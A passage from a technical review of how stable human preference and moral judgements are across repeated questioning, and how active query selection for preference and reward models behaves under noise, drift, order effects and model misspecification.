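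Accidental choices probably explain little of this. After each choice in the second study, a window named the chosen patient and let the participant confirm or go back, and participants went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't fit the data either, because on all three contested pairs, answers that differed from a participant's usual choice took longer than the others, with a median of eight seconds compared with six.

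### Close comparisons change most

Boerstler and colleagues found a better explanation in how close the two patients were by each participant's own standards, measured as the gap between the patients' scores under that participant's fitted weights. On the contested pairs, a larger gap went with greater stability (a correlation of 0.43). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. One of the obvious pairs differed in five features, as the contested pairs did, and participants were still 99% stable on it.

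*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs of kidney patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20% and was lowest on the two easiest pairs. People whose fitted models relied on more features were less stable. The 404 were a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, so these figures describe only those willing to keep coming back.

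Response noise alone would make someone change their answers more often on close pairs, even if their weights never changed. In the Bradley-Terry model, an option with a score lead of 1.8 wins 86% of the time, and one with a lead of 4.6 wins 99% of the time. Instability on close pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's assumptions fail. To show misspecification, an analyst has to find changes that the fitted scores can't explain.

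One of Boerstler and colleagues' results may reflect a mismatch in the opposite direction. Their regression across all six pairs predicts 86% stability when the two scores are equal, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would predict about 59%, as for the coin-tossers. The 86% is rough, because the regression fits a straight line to stability, which cannot exceed 100%, and because the weights are uncertain. But some people may have held firm views on pairs that a weighted sum treated as ties. For example, someone who always favours the patient with more dependents will give the same answer however close the weighted scores are.

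Some participants may have been indifferent between two patients and picked one at random each time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person's way of deciding could be stable even though their answers change. A developer can't simply avoid close pairs, because they are often the most informative.

### Changes in the fitted model

The six repeated pairs are a small part of each session. To use the remaining answers, both teams fitted a separate model to each session and checked whether models from different sessions made the same predictions. Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73 to 75% for models of two different people.

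Much of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. To estimate how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules without error. The models fitted to these simulated sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with 80% for real participants, and the researchers took the gap as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. However, ordinary response noise, which the simulated participants lacked, would also make the fitted models differ. A fairer baseline would give the simulated participants fixed weights and as much noise as real people showed on the repeated pairs.

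Keswani and colleagues corrected for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. The researchers found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but response noise of a constant size would not produce such a decline.

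They then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. "Unstable" here means only that a person was in the less stable half.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | How the models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | The most important feature gained weight |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many features in use throughout |
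| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The importance of the features shifted considerably |

Keswani and colleagues infer three mechanisms of change from these patterns. People with stable answers simplified their decisions by relying increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. People with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way, which may be why they often changed their answers. People who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, or perhaps answered more randomly. They also answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models.

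The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in feature importance for the group that was unstable on both measures. That total adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Random error in the fitted models would make it grow even if the person's weights stayed the same.

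Simplification has at least two possible causes. Tired participants may look only at the feature they care about most, or people may work out what they think as they answer. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but that the developer can't tell from the choices alone which one occurred. Either way, the questioning would have caused the change, so it would be order dependence rather than drift. A control group that answered only the first and last sessions would help show how much people simplify without the practice in between.

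### Prediction errors

Unstable participants were also harder to predict. For each person, Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network as its scoring function on 80% of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. This reduced the gap to 5 percentage points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups.

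A model can have a higher error rate even if it has learned the right preferences. If someone departs from their usual answer on 15% of queries, a model that perfectly predicts their usual answers will still be wrong 15% of the time. Some gap was also bound to appear because the researchers grouped people partly by how well models from one session matched models from the next.

The growth of errors over time is better evidence of changing preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on successive batches of ten queries from later sessions. For participants who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly with the number of queries since training when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4. The rise was just short of significant for session 2. A more detailed regression in the appendix relates errors to the logarithm of the query number.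 If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in query number raised this group's error rate by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the training session, and the most stable group's by up to 2.5 points.

Constant response noise would make a model equally unreliable on the next day and a week later, so something else must have changed. Drift could explain the change, but fatigue could also have made later answers noisier, or the intervening questions could have changed how people decided. The growth is also modest. In the model trained on session 1, for example, the initial gap between the most and least stable groups was about 10 points, several times the later increase.

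### When the order stays the same

Both kidney studies placed the repeated pairs at new positions in each session. A participant might first see a pair after several patients with many dependents, and next after several patients with long working hours. If the answer changes, the cause could be the different preceding queries, drift or random error.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong removed one of these possibilities by keeping each participant's question order the same both times. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one death would save five people, in a random order for each person, and repeated them six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to recognise the cases.

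On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, with a range of 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, which meant "neither". Just over half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. These reversals were usually large, averaging 3.6 points. So even when the question order stayed the same, judgements changed about as often as in the kidney studies, although the tasks and scales differ too much for an exact comparison.

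A third round of questions tested whether people had changed their minds for good. Among the 241 participants who remained, those who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again between the second and third. A second crossing returns a person to their original side, which looks more like wavering than a lasting change of view. Participants who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that most changes probably did not result from new reasons.

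People's answers to these dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. Ratings from the first two rounds had a correlation of 0.66, which is within the range of about 0.44 to 0.82 found for other questionnaires on moral views.

The possible causes of a changed answer depend on which answers a researcher compares:

| Answers compared | Random error | Different preceding queries | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
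| Same session, different positions | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Different sessions, new order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different sessions, same order | Yes | No | Yes |

If people change their answers more often between sessions than within one, drift may explain the difference. The preceding questions may explain why answers change, if they change more often in a new order than in the same one. Keswani and colleagues' study and the second study by Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions both within and between sessions, but their stability scores pool the two. Neither study isolated the effect of order by keeping the order fixed for some participants. Even with a fixed order, the first session could influence answers in the second.

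The researchers could still test the kidney data for order effects within a session, because the pair before each repeated one was chosen at random. They could check for carry-over from one pair to the next in the same way as with crowdsourced labels.

### Feedback on AI outputs

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely ask an annotator the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should, because an answer may not express a preference. The paper ranks answers by how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes, which people give only because the task requires an answer, are at the low end. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important, reveal something but may not carry over to other contexts. Genuine preferences reveal the most, though they too may be unsettled. Measurement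 artefacts, such as a high score from someone who misread the response, reveal nothing.

The researchers applied these categories to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and gave it two scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

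These cases can't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected them for large differences. The categories also depend on judgements about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, on the grounds that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about them. But careless use of the rating scale would produce the same scores, and differences in context might too, because identical exchanges can follow different conversations, and a reply that suits one may be out of place in the other.

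Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures use the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so neither figure measures how often people change their answers.

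To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on that theme.

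But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues deliberately included a wide range. Someone who gives a harmless question about privacy 10 points and a dangerous one 90 is making a sensible distinction, yet this measure would tend to treat them as less consistent than someone who gives both 80. It may therefore partly measure how finely people distinguish between prompts.

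People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those from people with above-median ratios. If the two halves are equal in size, removing the "inconsistent" half raises the overall average by half the difference, or 6.6 points.

To reach verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The reported 18.6% is close to the combined total of 28 out of 150, which would mean it includes verdicts that changed when the researchers removed the more consistent annotators. Many of the prompts are borderline by design, so removing the more lenient raters would change some verdicts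 even if every rater were perfectly consistent.

Repeating questions can't detect every problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time, but may not be judging what the developer intended.

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the comparison queries that developers use. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both, but only one used personal information about the participant. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was slight.

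The gap is in the same direction as the kidney results, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the 75 judgements were independent. They came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still. Participants could also answer that the responses were about the same, so some of the 24 disagreements may involve ties rather than reversals of preference. If all 24 were reversals and everyone were equally consistent, 68% agreement would correspond to 20% instability on the measure used in the kidney studies.

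Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) appear much more consistent. They rated pairs of language-model responses on five-point scales, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the two responses in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This test is lenient, since a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also pass. The study was about how similar models' outputs are, and similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

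*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences because slight ones were so inconsistent. That left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had preferred one response. The model predicted the preferred response 72.8% of the time, almost the same as the 74% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences three days later. A higher score may still be possible. If people agree with themselves 74% of the time because both answers contain random error, each answer matches their usual preference about 85% of the time, and a perfect model could predict the answer that often. The same calculation puts the limit at about 71% for slight preferences, which people repeated less than 60% of the time.

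## Why choosing questions from past answers can magnify or limit the damage

Active selection tends to choose close comparisons, where people change their answers most often. Whether this does harm depends on why the answers change. If the only cause is the random error that the Bradley-Terry model already includes, the case for active selection is strong.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a learner who picks the pairs can recover the weights in a weighted sum of features from a manageable number of answers, with or without noise. A learner who receives pairs from a fixed source can't do this in general, even if every answer is correct. For example, if every pair differed in only one feature, correct answers would show whether each feature raises or lowers the sum, but not how large its weight is relative to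 the others.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead aimed to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in a pool. They proved an upper limit on the number of answers their method needs. The main term of this limit is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, if the score differences are not too large. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, proved a similar limit on the errors in a ranking.

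All three proofs assume one fixed set of weights. Bergström and colleagues also state outright that each answer is independent of previous comparisons.

### Close calls

In the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information from one answer is

information = p(1 − p) Δx Δxᵀ

where p is the chance of choosing A and Δx is the list of feature differences between A and B. The product Δx Δxᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of features. Adding up these tables over all the answers and inverting the total gives the approximate variance of the estimated weights. With a single feature, the information is just p(1 − p) times the squared difference. An answer about two patients with equal scores then carries 5.5 times as much information as an answer about a pair with a score lead of 3, if the feature differences are the same.

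Zhao and Jun add that a learner who only needs to know the winner can ignore pairs that are already settled. They would skip a pair with an estimated lead of 2 ± 1.5, where the winner is clear despite the wide margin of error, and ask about one with a lead of 0.2 ± 0.5, where the winner is still in doubt. Older criteria that only reduce the widest margin would choose the first pair, so Zhao and Jun's rule favours close calls even more strongly.

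The factor p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, so a small shift in the score difference changes the choice probability most when the scores are close. Suppose something outside the model, such as an earlier question, adds 0.4 to A's lead. If the scores were equal before, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 60%. If A already led by 3, it rises only from 95% to 97%.

It is tempting to conclude that close pairs give worse estimates, but the sensitivity and the information largely offset each other. For a single feature, small disturbances δ to the lead cause an error in the fitted weight of approximately

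error ≈ Σ p(1 − p) Δx δ / Σ p(1 − p) (Δx)²

If all the pairs are equally close, p(1 − p) cancels. The error then depends on the size of the feature differences and on whether the disturbances tend to favour the patient with more of the feature. Disturbances without this tendency average out over many answers, whether the pairs are close or easy.

Close calls even give some protection against slips. If one answer in ten is a random click, the chance of choosing A stays at 50% for a tied pair but falls from 99% to 94% for a pair that A would almost always win. A model that makes no allowance for slips would then estimate A's lead as 2.8 instead of 4.6.

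Preference noise is more troublesome because it grows with the feature differences, and active selection favours pairs with large differences that cancel out, such as a patient with many more dependents and one who can work many more hours. The Bradley-Terry model then overestimates how much information these answers contain and becomes overconfident. Close pairs may also be noisier than expected for other reasons. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) estimated that response error in a survey about laptop bags was 16% larger when software chose pairs of nearly equal value than when respondents saw a fixed set. However, the respondents rated how strongly they preferred an option rather than just choosing one.

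Close pairs are of little use if the two patients are nearly identical. Ge and colleagues show that when a passive learner receives only such pairs, the number of answers it needs grows exponentially as the allowed error rate falls. An active learner can avoid these pairs. Bergström and colleagues, for example, multiply p(1 − p) by the uncertainty in the pair's predicted lead, and this uncertainty is small when the patients are nearly identical.

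### Confidence in outdated answers

A program that treats a person's earlier answers as certain may never detect that the person's judgement has changed. Suppose that in every query Patient A has a dependent and Patient B has waited longer. B's extra waiting time runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning ten years. The participant chooses B if the extra time is above a personal threshold of 0.30, or three years, and otherwise chooses A. The program uses bisection, always asking about the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be.

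| Query | B's extra waiting time | Choice | Threshold must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | B | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | A | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

The proofs describe bisection's advantage over random queries. Five answers narrow the range to about 0.03 with bisection, while five random queries would leave an average range of 0.31. Matching bisection would take about 63 random queries.

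Now suppose the participant's threshold moves to 0.70. The sixth query is at 0.297, and the participant chooses A. The program raises the lower end of the range to 0.297 and asks about 0.305, where the participant chooses A again. Every later query falls inside the old range and gets the same answer, so the estimate rises towards 0.3125 but can go no higher. As the range narrows, the estimate appears more certain, even though it is less than half the true threshold. None of the answers contradicts an earlier one, so the data don't reveal the error.

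Random queries would reveal the change, because the participant now gives the opposite answer whenever B's extra waiting time is between 0.30 and 0.70, which happens in 40% of random queries. Suppose the first five queries were also random, and the program picks the threshold that contradicts the fewest answers. On average, new answers in that range equal the old ones in number after five more queries and outnumber them after seven or eight. The new threshold then contradicts fewer answers than the old one.

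The fault lies mainly in assuming that answers contain no errors. A program that allows for a 10% error rate never rules out any threshold completely, because an answer that contradicts a threshold only makes it nine times less likely (0.9 / 0.1) relative to thresholds that fit the answer. The most informative query is then the one that splits the probability in half.

If this program treats all thresholds as equally likely at the start and the participant answers without error, its first five queries are at 0.50, 0.28, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.29. After these answers, 72% of the probability lies between 0.29 and 0.33, and 1.3% lies above 0.5. When the threshold moves to 0.70, the participant keeps choosing A, and each answer raises the probability of all the higher thresholds. The queries climb slowly at first and then jump. The program's middle estimate is 0.68 after seven new answers and 0.70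 after ten. Active selection recovers about as fast as random selection and ends with a much more precise estimate.

This program still gives old answers as much weight as new ones, so recovery takes longer the more questions it has already asked. Each new answer multiplies the probability of the higher thresholds by 1.8 until they have half of the total probability. Before the change, each pair of answers, one in each direction, multiplied it by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the change came after 50 questions, recovery would take over 40 more. Random selection has the same problem, because its new answers also have to outnumber the old ones. Faster recovery requires a model that allows for changing preferences.

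A fitted Bradley-Terry model falls between these two programs. It never gives an answer zero probability, but with large weights it can give an unexpected answer on an easy pair a probability close to zero. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by allowing for random answers, which limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to 95:5. The damage also depends on how far the threshold moves. If it had moved only to 0.32, the error-free program would have ended up less than 0.01 away from it.

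### Carry-over that follows the questions

With order dependence, the answers can mislead a program even if the person's underlying weights stay fixed. The effect follows from a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = logistic(w·Δx + γc)

Here w·Δx is the usual weighted sum of feature differences, c is a summary of the earlier questions, and γ is the strength of their influence. The standard model leaves out γc, so this term acts as the disturbance δ in the formula for the error in a fitted weight. If c tends to be high when a feature difference is high, the fitted weight on that feature will be too high.

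Suppose that Patient A has either one or three more dependents than Patient B, and that B can always work 16 more hours a week than A. With weights of 0.4 per dependent and 0.05 per hour, A's lead is −0.4 with one extra dependent and +0.4 with three. Let c be +1 if the previous query had three extra dependents and −1 if it had one, and let γ be 0.2. A participant who has just seen a patient with three extra dependents then favours Patient A slightly more in the next query.

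| Order of queries | A's lead with one extra dependent | A's lead with three | Fitted weight per dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.4 on average | 0.4 on average | Just under 0.4 |
| Long runs of the same kind | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alternating kinds | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the patients also differ in waiting time, and waiting time is unrelated to query order, the fitted weight on waiting time stays at about 0.1 per year. After long runs, the model would therefore value a dependent as much as six years of waiting, and after alternating queries as much as two years, when the correct figure is four.

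Random order removes the systematic error because it makes c independent of the current feature differences. The fitted weight is still slightly too low, at 0.396, because carry-over makes the choices look a little noisier than they are. In a short session, c and the number of dependents will also be correlated by chance. With 60 queries, this correlation is typically about 0.13 in either direction, which would change the weight by about 0.03, compared with the error of 0.2 in the long runs.

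Active selection by bisection creates runs of similar questions as it closes in on a threshold, while a rule that seeks variety may alternate between dissimilar ones. Because active selection also responds to the participant's answers, two people with different preference weights will see different sequences and experience different carry-over between questions. Some of the apparent difference between their preferences may therefore come from the questions they saw.

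A program can record every question it asks, so it can calculate c and estimate γ along with the weights. This only works if c and the feature differences sometimes vary separately. In the long runs they almost always match, so the analyst can't tell from the answers whether the participant cares a lot about dependents or is reacting to the previous query. A few random queries would help separate the two. The analyst also needs to choose the right summary of the history, which could involve the last question, the last ten or the earlier answers. The numbers in this example are invented, so they illustrate how the bias would arise but not how large it would be with real people.

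### The dispute over adaptive surveys

Statisticians call a variable endogenous if it is related to the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. Adaptive questions seem endogenous even without carry-over, because each one depends on earlier answers and therefore on the errors in them. Market researchers have argued over whether this biases the results of conjoint analysis, which estimates the value of product features from people's responses to products that combine them.

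Hauser and Toubia criticised a widely used program that shows people two products with nearly equal predicted values and asks how strongly they prefer one. They simulated 1,000 respondents with identical preferences, each answering 20 of these questions. The estimates were too high for every feature. A true value of 10 was estimated at 11.8 on average, and a true value of 100 at 111.6, so the smaller value had the larger relative error.

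Hauser and Toubia explain this bias as a winner's curse, named after the tendency of auction winners to overpay. The program picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference, and the prediction is often that small because of errors in earlier answers. The true difference then tends to be larger than predicted, and the resulting updates raise most of the estimates. When they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias was no longer significant.

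In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the bias grew over about the first 20 questions and then levelled off. They warn that this could falsely suggest that people's values change as they answer more questions. A rise in a fitted weight during an active session is therefore weak evidence of drift.

Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that the problem disappears under the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about a model's parameters. When analysing the answers, someone who follows this principle can ignore how the program chose the questions, because that choice cancels out, as described earlier for Bayesian updates.

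The two results are compatible because the researchers judge estimates differently. Hauser and Toubia ask how far the estimates would be off on average if someone repeated the survey many times with the same true values, while Liu and colleagues ask what to conclude from the answers in hand. Estimates based on a correct likelihood can be off on average in small samples, even if they approach the true values as the data grow.

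Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, give another reason for the disagreement. The program that Hauser and Toubia studied first asks people to rate the importance of each feature, then uses these ratings to choose the pairs. According to Danaf and colleagues, Hauser and Toubia's simulation left the ratings out of the final estimation, so the likelihood was incomplete.

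Danaf and colleagues extended the argument to choices. They proved that adaptive selection needs no correction if the first questions don't depend on the person's preferences and the analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question. They then simulated 10,000 people choosing transport plans in 16 rounds, with random options in the first two rounds and personalised recommendations after that. The true average value of access to public transport was 1.00. Using all 16 rounds, they estimated it at 0.99. Without the first two rounds, they estimated it at 1.91 from the third round alone, 1.18 from rounds three to five, and 1.00 from rounds three to sixteen.

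Leaving out the early answers causes bias because the recommendations depend on them. People who care about public transport see more plans that include it, so the options they see contain information about their preferences that is missing from a likelihood without the early answers. A developer training a reward model that also estimates how preferences vary between people could make the same mistake by using an old reward model to choose pairs and then training the new one only on the new answers.

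This is a problem when preferences drift, because an obvious way to keep up is to discard old answers. Discarding them is safer in a model of a single person. Danaf and colleagues cite earlier work on an adaptive transport survey, which found significant bias in models that combined several respondents but not in models of individuals. If the model of the answers is correct, then given the person's current weights, the choice of question is independent of the error in the next answer, even if that choice was based on answers since discarded.

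The dispute also matters less for comparison queries, because Hauser and Toubia's criticism applies to questions that ask for the strength of a preference and are chosen so that the predicted difference between the options is close to zero. When they tested an adaptive method that asks for simple choices, they found no significant difference in bias between its questions and a fixed set.

Ignorability still depends on a correct model of the answers. Danaf and colleagues assume stable preferences, and say their analysis extends to changing preferences only if the model explicitly represents the change. For example, the model could let the amount of randomness in the answers vary with the question number, to allow for learning and fatigue. In the bisection example, the estimate was wrong because the program assumed a fixed threshold and error-free answers, so correcting for how it chose its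 questions would have made no difference.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model

When no set of weights fits a person exactly, the estimate depends on which questions the program asks. Suppose a participant cares about a patient's first two dependents but not about any others. A weighted sum fitted to pairs with zero to two dependents will give dependents a high weight, and one fitted to pairs with two to four will give them a weight of about zero. Neither weight is right for the whole range. The fitted weights are the best compromise for the mix of pairs the program asks about, and active selection can choose a different mix from the one random selection draws from.

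*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated people who chose whether to accept gambles. Each gamble had one chance of winning money and another of losing it, and declining it changed nothing. The program chose from 200 gambles and fitted a model based on expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, active and random selection reached nearly the same accuracy, but active selection reached it faster.

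The researchers then made the simulated people follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. The fitted model could not reproduce this behaviour, and over 100 questions active selection gave systematically worse predictions than random selection. The disadvantage was generally greater when the fitted model was further from the truth. In related simulations that fitted straight lines to curved data, adding more data did not remove the disadvantage.

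Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise than there really was reduced the disadvantage. Allowing for errors also helped in the bisection example, but apparently for a different reason. In their linear simulations, the improvement was almost the same when the program kept the questions it had chosen under the lower noise assumption, so it did not come from asking better questions. Their measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a model that assumes more noise makes less confident predictions, so it may score better even if its weights are no closer to the truth.

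Another remedy is to reweight the answers. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that training usually minimises the average loss over the labelled examples, which stands in for the average over the whole population. Active selection breaks this link because some examples are more likely to get a label than others. For a large pool, their correction gives each answer a weight of approximately

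weight ≈ 1 / (number of pairs left × probability of choosing this pair)

The correction gives every answer a weight of 1 under random selection. Under active selection, it gives less weight to answers about pairs the rule was likely to choose and more to answers about pairs it was unlikely to choose. This removes the bias completely only if every remaining pair has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives the others no chance, but a developer can fix this by occasionally picking a pair at random or by turning the scores into selection probabilities.

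The first of these fixes can remove most of the benefit of active selection. Suppose a program has 10,000 candidate pairs, asks 100 questions, and picks at random 10% of the time. Each randomly chosen pair then has a weight of about 10, and each of the others has a weight close to zero, so about ten random answers would determine almost the entire fit. Turning the scores into probabilities spreads the weight more evenly, as long as the rule doesn't favour some pairs too strongly.

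Farquhar and colleagues found that their correction helped simple models such as linear regression, where every example affects the whole fit. For neural networks with relatively little data, it was often ineffective or even harmful. They explain that such networks tend to overfit and that the bias from active selection can partly offset this. The correction may therefore suit a weighted sum for one kidney participant better than a large neural reward model. It also corrects only the mix of questions, so it doesn't fix answers that are out of date or reflect carry-over.

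Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why a biased choice of questions sometimes helps. An active learner uses its model twice, once to fit the answers and once to choose the questions, so a mistake in the model can affect both. For any input, they compare the true value f\*, the prediction f̄ of the best model available, and the prediction f̂ of the model that the program actually learned:

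(f̂ − f\*)² = (f̄ − f\*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term on the right is the error that no amount of data can remove, and the second is the error from learning from limited data. The last term is positive if the two errors point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. If the truth is 5 and the best available model predicts 6, a learned prediction of 6.5 has a squared error of 2.25 and one of 5.5 has a squared error of 0.25, although both are 0.5 away from the best available model's prediction. Tang and colleagues call the first case amplification and the second de-amplification.

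They also derived an upper bound on the average error. It multiplies the squared misfit of the best available model by the largest ratio between how often a type of input occurs in use and how often the program asks about it. If pairs involving young patients make up 20% of real decisions but only 2% of the questions, the largest ratio is at least ten. The true error may be far below the bound, but the formula shows how a small misfit can become a large one when the program rarely asks about inputs that are common in use.

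Based on this analysis, Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that multiplies a query's expected information by scores for how representative it is and how likely it is to offset the model's error. Calculating the last score exactly would require knowing the truth, so the rule favours queries on which the current model disagrees with a second model trained on the same data. In simulations of curve fitting, locating sound sources and timing blood samples, the combined rule gave better predictions than random selection or information alone when the model was wrong. In the sound and blood-sample simulations, it did so with the least representative set of queries, so choosing representative queries isn't the only way to limit the damage.

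None of these three simulations involved preferences. The theory also assumes that the same query has the same distribution of answers during training and in later use. A wrong but unchanging model of a person's preferences meets this condition, but drift and order dependence violate it because the answer to a pair then depends on when the program asks about it or what it asked before.

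## Simulated people whose preferences change during questioning

In a simulation, researchers can change a person's preferences at a chosen moment and measure exactly how far the learned weights are from the true ones. Keswani and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of active selection for moral preferences, which compared two active methods with random selection. After a small or early change, the active methods usually kept or regained their lead over random selection, but after a large, late change they often did no better and sometimes did worse.

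### The simulated participants

Each simulated participant scores an option with a weighted sum of its features and always picks the option with the higher score. Keswani and colleagues drew every weight at random between −1 and 1. The options had between 3 and 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10, and participants answered between 5 and 50 queries. Every result is an average over 50 participants.

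The version-space method selected the pair closest to the current decision boundary, the Bayesian method selected the pair with the highest mutual information, and the baseline selected pairs at random. All three then learned the weights with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the two kinds of answer by the widest possible margin. The Bayesian method used its distribution over weights only to choose queries. Any difference in accuracy therefore came from the choice of queries.

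The main measure was accuracy, the share of 1,000 new pairs on which the learned weights picked the same option as the participant. The researchers also measured the distance between the learned and true weights, with similar results. When participants had stable preferences and answered without error, both active methods beat random selection in every case.

### Four kinds of change

In the main runs, participants changed their preferences once, after about 10, 20 or 30 queries. Some simplified by keeping only their most important feature, as people might do to save effort. Others kept a single feature picked at random. A third group started with one feature and later considered all of them. The most drastic change replaced all the weights with new random ones. In the appendix, Keswani and colleagues add milder changes, in which participants simplify to their top two or four features, or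 start with two or four and expand to all of them.

These changes differ greatly in how many choices they reverse. If the feature differences between options are spread evenly in all directions, the share of choices that reverse equals the angle between the old and new weight vectors divided by 180°. With ten features drawn as in the study, the square of the largest weight averages about a quarter of the squared length of the weight vector. If only that weight is kept, the cosine of the angle is about √0.25 = 0.5, so the angle is about 60° and about a third of the choices reverse. The same calculation gives rough figures for the other changes.

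| Change, with ten features | Share of choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Between the top four features and all ten | 17% |
| Between the top two features and all ten | 26% |
| Between the top feature and all ten | 33% |
| From all ten features to a random one | 41% |
| To entirely new weights | 50% |

### Recovery after the change

Both active methods were always ahead of random selection before the preferences changed. With five features, when participants started judging by their top feature alone after 10 queries, the Bayesian method overtook random selection again within about 10 more. When they switched to entirely new weights, it took up to 20. The version-space method took longer to recover.

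With ten features, the results were worse. If participants simplified to their top feature after 20 or 30 queries, both active methods were about as accurate as random selection or less accurate for the rest of the run. Simplifying to a random feature caused a larger initial drop in accuracy, as expected from the shares in the table. The active methods recovered least well from a complete switch. But when participants kept their top four features, both active methods recovered and beat random selection in every setting tested.

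Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the active methods' reliance on earlier answers when choosing new questions. Giving old and new answers equal weight also slows recovery, even under random selection. A rough calculation shows how much, if least squares replaces the support vector machine and there are enough random queries to make sampling error negligible:

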